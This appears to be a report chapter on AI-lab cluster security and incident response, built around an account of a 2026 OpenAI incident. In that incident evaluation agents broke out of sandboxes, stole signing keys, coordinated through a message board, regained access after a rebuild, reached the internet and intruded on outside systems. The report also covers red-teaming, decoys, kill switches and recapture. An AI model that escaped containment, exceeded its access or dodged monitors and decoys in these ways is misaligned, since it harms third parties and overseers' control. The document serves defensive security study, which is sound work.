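An agent's instructions also affect how often it attacks systems outside its assigned target. OpenAI created a test of this after the July incident. In preliminary experiments, the production version of OpenAI's coding program and instructions could reduce the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the rate under the plainer instructions the company uses to evaluate research models. A laboratory that tested only the production version would greatly underestimate the risk from its own evaluations.

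Engineers can avoid the guesswork by assuming that each service fails in turn and recalculating the graph each time. This produces a list of consequences, such as "if the repository fails, sandboxes can reach the build system", which they can work through from the worst down without estimating how likely each failure is. This method would have drawn attention to OpenAI's package repository before anyone knew about its flaws. However, almost every cluster has some service, usually in the management plane, whose failure exposes everything, and engineers can't tell from the list how much effort to spend on it compared with the others.

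### Attacking the cluster on purpose

A graph contains only the paths its builders know about. A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, can find others.

In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the systems and to staff who could answer questions. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced records of agents carrying out hidden attacks and a small test of whether a model can think of attack strategies.

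The findings are good evidence that an outsider with inside access can find problems a company's own staff missed. They are weaker evidence about blast radius, because the exercise covered only some systems and METR did not publish a measure of how far an agent could have spread. One person working for three weeks also can't try everything that hundreds of cooperating agents might.

A red team could test spread by starting in an ordinary research sandbox with an ordinary run's credential. It would use several agents that can share what they find, because OpenAI's agents did so in July. It would record each machine, credential and service the agents reached, and how long they took. If they reached something the graph showed as unreachable, the graph is missing an arrow, and engineers should look for the same mistake elsewhere.

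The test should continue until somebody stops it, because a test that ends at the alert would be passed even if staff then let the activity continue. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of model reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff did receive an alert on 27 June, and they let the evaluation run.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. If an intruder had a 10% chance of crossing a boundary, 29 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. A laboratory therefore needs about 29 failures to be fairly confident that the chance is below 10%, and about 150 to be fairly confident that it is below 2%. A hundred copies of one model trying the same idea don't count as a hundred independent attempts. The agents that tried to regain control of OpenAI's rebuilt repository failed for four days before they succeeded.

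Red-teaming with AI agents is itself risky. The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of a test of hacking ability. A lab that has capable agents attack its research cluster needs an outer boundary that does not depend on the controls being tested, and a way to shut the agents down from outside the cluster. The most destructive attacks would be safer to run on a copy of the cluster with fake weights, although a copy may lack the forgotten accounts and hastily made exceptions that make the real cluster vulnerable.

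### Checking the rules continuously

A red team's report can go out of date as soon as someone changes a firewall rule. OpenAI plans to use its own models to test its research environments regularly for flaws in software, supporting services and configuration. Its existing security and red teams are carrying out the first assessments, and it wants to move towards continuous testing by agents that work with less human direction.

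Testing is meant to check what OpenAI calls "critical security invariants", conditions that must always hold. An invariant might be that no sandbox can connect to weight storage, or that no research credential can change network rules. A small program called a prober can run in a sandbox, try the forbidden action every few minutes and raise an alarm if it works. OpenAI is adding such probers to test whether its controls still work.

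Probers can't try every possible connection. The 10,000-machine cluster has 16 million pairs of a research machine and a machine in another zone. At 1,000 attempts a second, checking one network port (a numbered channel for connections) on each pair takes about four and a half hours, and checking all 65,535 ports would take 33 years. Engineers can instead catch mistakes in the firewall rules by calculating which connections the rules allow, and use probers on a sample of connections to find firewalls that don't follow the rules. A prober that tries only direct connections will still miss a path through a shared service.

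Decoys help detect an intruder that is already inside. A decoy might be a credential that appears to unlock model weight storage but opens nothing, or a database full of invented records. Because no legitimate program uses it, any use deserves attention. OpenAI says it is adding such tripwires. If a tenth of the credentials an intruder finds are decoys and it tries 20 at random, the chance that it uses at least one decoy is about 88%.

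In an AI laboratory, an agent might also use a decoy credential while trying to finish an ordinary task. The alert would still be valid, because nobody gave the agent that credential. Keeping the decoys secret is harder. Agents that can search internal documents, code and chat may find the list of decoys and avoid them, so the security team has to store the list where no agent can read it. If no decoy is used, the team still learns nothing about routes that have no decoys.

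### RAND's five security levels

Red teams and reachability calculations produce detailed results that are hard to compare between companies. The most common shared scale comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It ranks a system by the strongest attacker it could probably stop from stealing the weights.

| Security level | Attackers the system should withstand |
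|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

The definition of SL5 is deliberately cautious and requires only that the claim be plausible. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the attackers at that level as having state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. They have published a first version of a standard for data centres that aim to meet SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

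*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are at roughly SL3, a rating they have not given themselves. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 security standard, which did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company. The article credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, an allowlist of programs that may run. It also counts the company's bandwidth limits as progress towards SL4, although Anthropic enforced them through the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

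Even SL3 may overstate how secure daily practice is. The article lists several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026, including the accidental exposure of Claude Code's source code, which required no skilled attacker.

Security levels are also a poor measure of blast radius. A company could guard its weight storage at SL4 and leave its 2,000 research machines in one flat zone. Rogue agents are also hard to place on the scale. A rogue agent starts with an insider's access, which suggests SL3, but OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown software flaws and worked in groups of hundreds.

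A single rating for a whole company can hide differences between its models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that some internal models, including versions without safety training and models deliberately trained to misbehave, need stronger protection than any model available to the public. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached its "Critical" level or are expected to. The article objects that a company may never evaluate a model built only for internal research, and so may never discover that the model needs those safeguards. It recommends an inventory of every internal model and the systems each one can access. Engineers need the same inventory to decide where to start a reachability calculation.

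### What outsiders can verify

Companies have good reason to keep the details of their clusters private. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in depth because the data could have shown an attacker how to break into it. Outsiders therefore see summaries and have to judge how much checking supports them.

Risk reports are the most informative of these. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes some of its security controls and groups its internal models by name, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets security goals for about a year ahead. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Such a review can test whether an argument makes sense and whether the company left out something important, but it can't confirm that a sandbox has no path to the weights unless the reviewer also inspects the cluster.

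Voluntary reviews also depend on the company's goodwill, and METR acknowledges that this shaped its pilot. The red-team exercise at Anthropic took place because an Anthropic employee proposed it.

Legal duties can compel some disclosure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that follow it state which attackers their security should withstand, and the code classes a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. Companies that sign it report to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions that the public cannot, and the public sees at most a summary.

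California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit.

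Audits required by law would reveal much more about blast radius if auditors could choose where each test starts. A company that picks the machine can pick one in a well-protected zone. An auditor could instead draw ten sandboxes at random, use the live configuration to calculate what each can reach, and have a red team try to reach it. The published results could be limited to the share of the cluster within reach, whether that share included weights or the management plane, and how long staff took to stop the test. These results would let outsiders compare companies while giving attackers very little help.

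## Retaking a compromised cluster zone by zone

A laboratory that finds agents running outside its control in one part of its cluster can shut down the whole cluster, or it can retake the affected zones while the others keep working. Retaking only those zones lets it keep serving customers and continue long training runs. This works only in a zone where four conditions hold, and engineers have to arrange most of them in advance.

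| Condition | Controls that supply it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| People can command the zone's machines by a route that avoids every compromised system | A separate management network and computers reserved for administration | Agents can read, block or alter the responders' commands |
| No credential the agents hold works in the zone | Narrow, short-lived credentials and a separate signing key for each zone | Agents log in again after the rebuild |
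| Trusted software exists to rebuild from | Hashes that two people have approved, and copies stored offline | Responders reinstall the agents' changes |
| People can close the zone's borders from outside | Segmentation and egress limits enforced outside the zone | Agents come back from a neighbouring zone |

Failing to meet one condition can make the other three useless. For example, if responders send new credentials over a route the agents control, the agents get those credentials too. The third condition, trusted software, only means that nobody has tampered with the software, which may still contain the flaw that let the agents in.

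A laboratory can test all four by retaking a healthy zone as an exercise. Staff assume that agents have administrator rights over everything in the zone, then try to rebuild it without relying on any of its systems or passwords.

### The order of work

1. Responders close the zone's borders at firewalls outside it and leave only the management route open. They cut off shared services too.
2. They stop issuing credentials to the zone and replace any signing key the agents may have copied. Services elsewhere must reject the old key.
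3. They halt the jobs. Without model output the agents can't choose new steps, but scripts they have already started keep running until somebody stops those as well. Responders copy a machine's memory before switching it off, because the contents disappear with the power.
4. They check the firmware and reinstall each machine from trusted copies. Deleting suspicious files one by one is quicker but leaves whatever nobody recognised.
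5. They search everything that survived the rebuild for leftovers, such as extra accounts, saved keys, scheduled tasks and altered packages.
6. They reopen the zone gradually, one connection at a time, starting with jobs that need few permissions.

Responders close the borders between zones first because agents in another zone could otherwise restart whatever has been halted. They should create the new signing key on a machine the agents never reached. The search is still necessary after a complete rebuild because researchers need their notes, datasets and half-finished code back, and recent work has no trusted copy.

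### Acting at once or mapping the intrusion

A human intruder who notices that one entry point has been closed may go quiet and return through another months later. Security teams therefore sometimes watch an intruder secretly until they think they have found every foothold, then remove all the footholds at once. If agents have ten footholds and responders have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, there is about a 65% chance that the responders miss at least one. If another day of watching raises the chance of finding each foothold to 99%, the chance of missing at least one falls to about 10%.

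The agents can also act during that day. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets and took over a node in the 5 hours and 34 minutes between OpenAI's first alert and its first steps to stop the evaluation. At that pace, agents might add footholds faster than responders could find them.

An AI laboratory can avoid much of this dilemma because its agents depend on its own inference servers. Responders can close the borders and stop model output without a map, then spend days examining the machines while the agents can't react. This fails if the agents can get answers from another company's model, or if they run a rogue deployment from their own copy of the weights. To find a rogue deployment, responders have to look for chips that are busy without a recorded job.

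Stopping early also means stopping for false alarms. Suppose a pause idles 2,000 research machines for an hour, while a compromise that nobody stops in time idles them for two weeks, or 336 hours. If pausing always prevents the longer stoppage, pausing for every alarm loses no more machine time than never pausing, as long as at least one alarm in 336 is real.

### OpenAI's first recapture

After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue, and the agents had another eight days in the package repository. On 5 July, while restoring the repository after its outage, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised storage areas and plug-ins that could run commands. OpenAI took the repository offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

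A rebuilt repository was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. OpenAI had removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could request. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the repository failed. But cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC.

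The rebuild had left the route through the repository in place, and the software had another flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired a damaged service without treating the agents as a group that would try again. OpenAI then launched new agents, including some running a model it had trained while the message board and the improvised internet access existed.

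On 13 July, agents stole the rebuilt repository's signing key. OpenAI missed the theft, so nobody replaced the key or looked for copies. The agents had left the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens in a part of the repository's cache that anyone could read without logging in.

The agents that used these files to regain administrator access on 19 July did not need any of the earlier agents to be running, so halting jobs would not have removed this access. Only a new signing key would have made the files useless. On 9 July, agents had also obtained ordinary access tokens valid for a year.

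### From 19 to 29 July

OpenAI's second response went much further.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | They ended 6 pods (groups of containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut the research containers' outbound access |
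| By 23 July | Teams reported that they had shut down all workloads using the internal model's family, and OpenAI locked down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the internal model, and to models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more little-used checkpoint of the same family, which they had missed |

OpenAI also reinstalled the nodes it knew were compromised and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. It moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

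Some access remained after the jobs ended. An agent created an administrator account on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55 UTC the next day, more than seven hours after they had started stopping the evaluation. The account did not belong to any run, so ending the runs left it in place. OpenAI's timeline also records the deletion of pods and disk volumes that agents had created at 17:11, before responders began stopping the runs. Responders would have missed these if they had searched only what was still running.

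The checkpoint found on 29 July points to a problem with inventory. OpenAI needed more than a week to find every running version of a model that only a few of its employees used. A list linking each checkpoint to the machines running it would have shortened the search considerably.

Reopening was slow and expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimate that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million, although outsiders cannot know the total. According to TechSpot, OpenAI paused research work in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, then resumed some of it under tighter controls. Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, had to wait until they met new requirements for sandboxes, network isolation, permissions, logging and simulated attacks.

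### Stopping agents within minutes

OpenAI's August plan made a pause the default response to any severe alert that staff could not show to be false within 30 minutes. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded. It planned tools to halt every evaluation of a given type or every run using a given kind of agent. It also intended to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return.

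OpenAI required the monitoring behind this rule for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covered. In a replay of the July records, the expanded system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

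On 20 September, the agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. The 30-minute rule failed even though detection worked, partly because people were relying on an automatic stop.

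Mediafax adds that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. When an agent didn't find the information it was looking for, reviewers had sometimes assumed that it hadn't gotten out.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central shutdown system for its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum delay of 35 seconds between a decision to stop a job and the end of its model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how the system works. Control Room gives each job an ID, and a job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches its ID to every request for model output, and the inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor has stopped the job, the check fails. The delay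 exists because the system stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs. An agent therefore cannot remove the check by rewriting its job's code. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that the job's code keeps running after the model output stops. A script that an agent has already started could go on copying files or changing accounts, so responders still have to close the borders and halt the machines.

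Control Room also covers only engines that consult it. OpenAI continuously checks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. In November this rule already applied to frontier research, and OpenAI was about to extend it to other research. The rule keeps agents from escaping control by crashing the service, but it also means that engineers can't count on research agents to help them repair it.

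### Maersk in 2017 and Facebook in 2021

Two older failures, neither involving AI, show how large companies can lack the conditions for recovery. In June 2017, NotPetya, a destructive program that spread between Windows computers, hit the shipping company Maersk. It wiped Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that hold user accounts and control who may use which systems. Bekker (2018), in *Bekker's Blog*, explains that Maersk had about 150 of them, which copied their data to one another so that any one could replace the rest. This protected against losing a few servers, but they were all connected to the same network, and NotPetya wiped them together.

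One controller survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Bekker places it in Ghana. Maersk's former security chief, interviewed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO*, says it was in Lagos, Nigeria, and that a company jet collected the hard drive. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cautions that the Ghana story comes from journalism rather than an official forensic report. The accounts do agree that Maersk rebuilt its network from a clean copy that happened to be offline.

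Maersk's recovery was also harder because its internet telephones did not work and the index of its backups was on an infected server. BTW Media reports that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, and lost $250 million to $300 million.

During Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, its software and data were intact, but its engineers lost their means of reaching them. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess that capacity, but it disconnected the data centres. A tool that checks such commands should have stopped it but had a bug, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*.

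Facebook employees could not get into offices or use the company's login. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where its own protections slowed them down. Infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan explains in Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* that the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is difficult to modify even with physical access. Engineers then restored services in stages to avoid power surges. The outage lasted about seven hours.

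Maersk's staff could reach its machines, but the company had almost no trusted copies of its accounts. Facebook lacked only a control path that did not depend on the network it had just broken. A laboratory could easily have both weaknesses, for example if it keeps its recovery instructions on an internal website that requires the identity service.

### Emergency access and its abuse

Emergency access is a prepared, logged way to act when the normal login or approval systems are unavailable or untrusted. For a cluster, it could consist of hardware keys sealed in safes in two buildings, a few reserved computers, and local accounts on the border firewalls and machine controllers. None of these can depend on the identity service, the secrets store or the office network. Staff also need printed phone numbers and a communication channel hosted outside the company.

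Any such route bypasses the usual approvals. A dishonest employee could declare an emergency to avoid asking a colleague. Agents could also cause an outage, then copy the emergency credentials when staff use them on a compromised computer. If Facebook had made its routers easier for engineers to change on site, an intruder in the building could have changed them more easily too.

Engineers can limit abuse of the emergency route by restricting what it can do. One person should be able to close borders and stop jobs, since the worst result is lost working time. Opening a border, creating an administrator or restoring a backup should still require two people, and the emergency route should not allow anyone to copy weights. If each of five approvers independently has an 80% chance of being reachable at night, at least one is reachable 99.97% of the time, so requiring one approver to start a shutdown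 adds almost no delay.

Opening a safe should alert someone outside the team that opened it, and a log that the team cannot edit should record what the team does next. Afterwards, staff replace every credential they used. They also need to practise using the credentials, because one that nobody has tried for two years may no longer work.

### When research is lost but training and inference are not

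The 10,000-machine cluster used earlier to calculate blast radius has 5,000 machines for training, 3,000 for inference and 2,000 for research. Suppose agents have administrator rights throughout the research zone. Each zone has its own signing key and administrators, and the border firewalls are outside the research zone.

At 09:00 a responder closes the research zone's borders. The inference servers stop answering research jobs but keep serving customers. Staff replace the research signing key, which doesn't affect tokens in the other zones. They also replace the credentials of every employee who recently logged in to a research machine, because the agents may have captured those credentials and some of the employees can also enter the training zone.

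Before declaring the other zones safe, engineers use the cluster graph to list every route that was open from the research zone in recent weeks, including shared services. They check the training and inference machines against the approved hashes and read the logs stored outside the research zone. If they find one compromised training machine, they have to treat the whole job it was part of as lost. A run that trains on text alone can continue during these checks, but a reinforcement learning run that uses research sandboxes has to wait.

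If the engineers can handle 200 machines at once and each batch takes 45 minutes, reinstalling all 2,000 takes seven and a half hours. Checking researchers' files probably takes longer. Staff can return plain text and data fairly quickly, but they should rebuild programs from reviewed source code. After that, they might reopen 50 machines for a day, 500 for another day, and then the rest.

If the whole process takes four days, the lab loses at most 8,000 machine-days. If it shut down the entire cluster for the same period, it would lose 40,000 machine-days and leave customers without service.

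### When the identity system is lost

Now suppose that one identity service covers the same cluster, and that agents control it and hold its signing key. The agents can then forge credentials for every zone and for the systems that set firewall rules. If a responder closes a border between zones, an agent can reopen it with a forged administrator token. Engineers have to log in through the identity service to rebuild the inference zone, and the agents can log in under the engineers' names.

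Replacing the signing key doesn't help while the agents control the identity service, which would hold the new key. They may also have added their own accounts to the list of administrators. Their credentials work in every zone, and the laboratory can't tell a responder's commands from an agent's. It therefore has to switch off the whole cluster without logging in through the identity service, for example by using emergency accounts on the machine controllers or cutting the power.

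The restart begins with a new identity service on clean machines, loaded from an offline backup. The backup's date matters because one made after the agents arrived may contain their accounts. Staff should practise restoring the backup on replacement hardware beforehand. Microsoft's *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest*, an older guide, warns that some backups of a domain controller may make the server unusable if staff restore them to a different machine, and recommends full server backups for such restores.

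Once the identity service works, engineers bring back the rest of the management plane, then storage and inference, then training, and finally research. They have to treat each zone as compromised until they have rebuilt or checked it. A separate emergency account for each border firewall would have helped only if engineers could also have set the firewalls to reject the identity service's credentials. If they could have done that, and the inference zone had also had a clean local login, the laboratory could have kept that zone running on its own.

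### What recapture cannot undo

Retaking every machine in the cluster does not delete copies of the weights that agents have already sent outside it. The laboratory can change passwords that agents have read, but it can't make a training method or an unpublished result secret again.

The effects of tampered training data remain in the model, so the usual remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the tampering. If agents changed the data ten days before anyone noticed, a job on 5,000 machines loses 1.2 million machine-hours. The loss grows if investigators later find that the tampering began earlier. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first wrote a file to its repository on 20 April, 68 days before the alert of 27 June. With a gap that long, the same job would lose about 8.2 million machine-hours.

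A model can also learn from an intrusion during training. OpenAI found that some runs had rewarded agents for using infrastructure they were not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour became more common as one of the runs continued. Reinstalling the cluster does not remove such behaviour from the model's weights. Mediafax reported that after the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead.

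Effects on other organisations can take months to find. Mediafax reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. By late September it had notified dozens of organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and its review was continuing.
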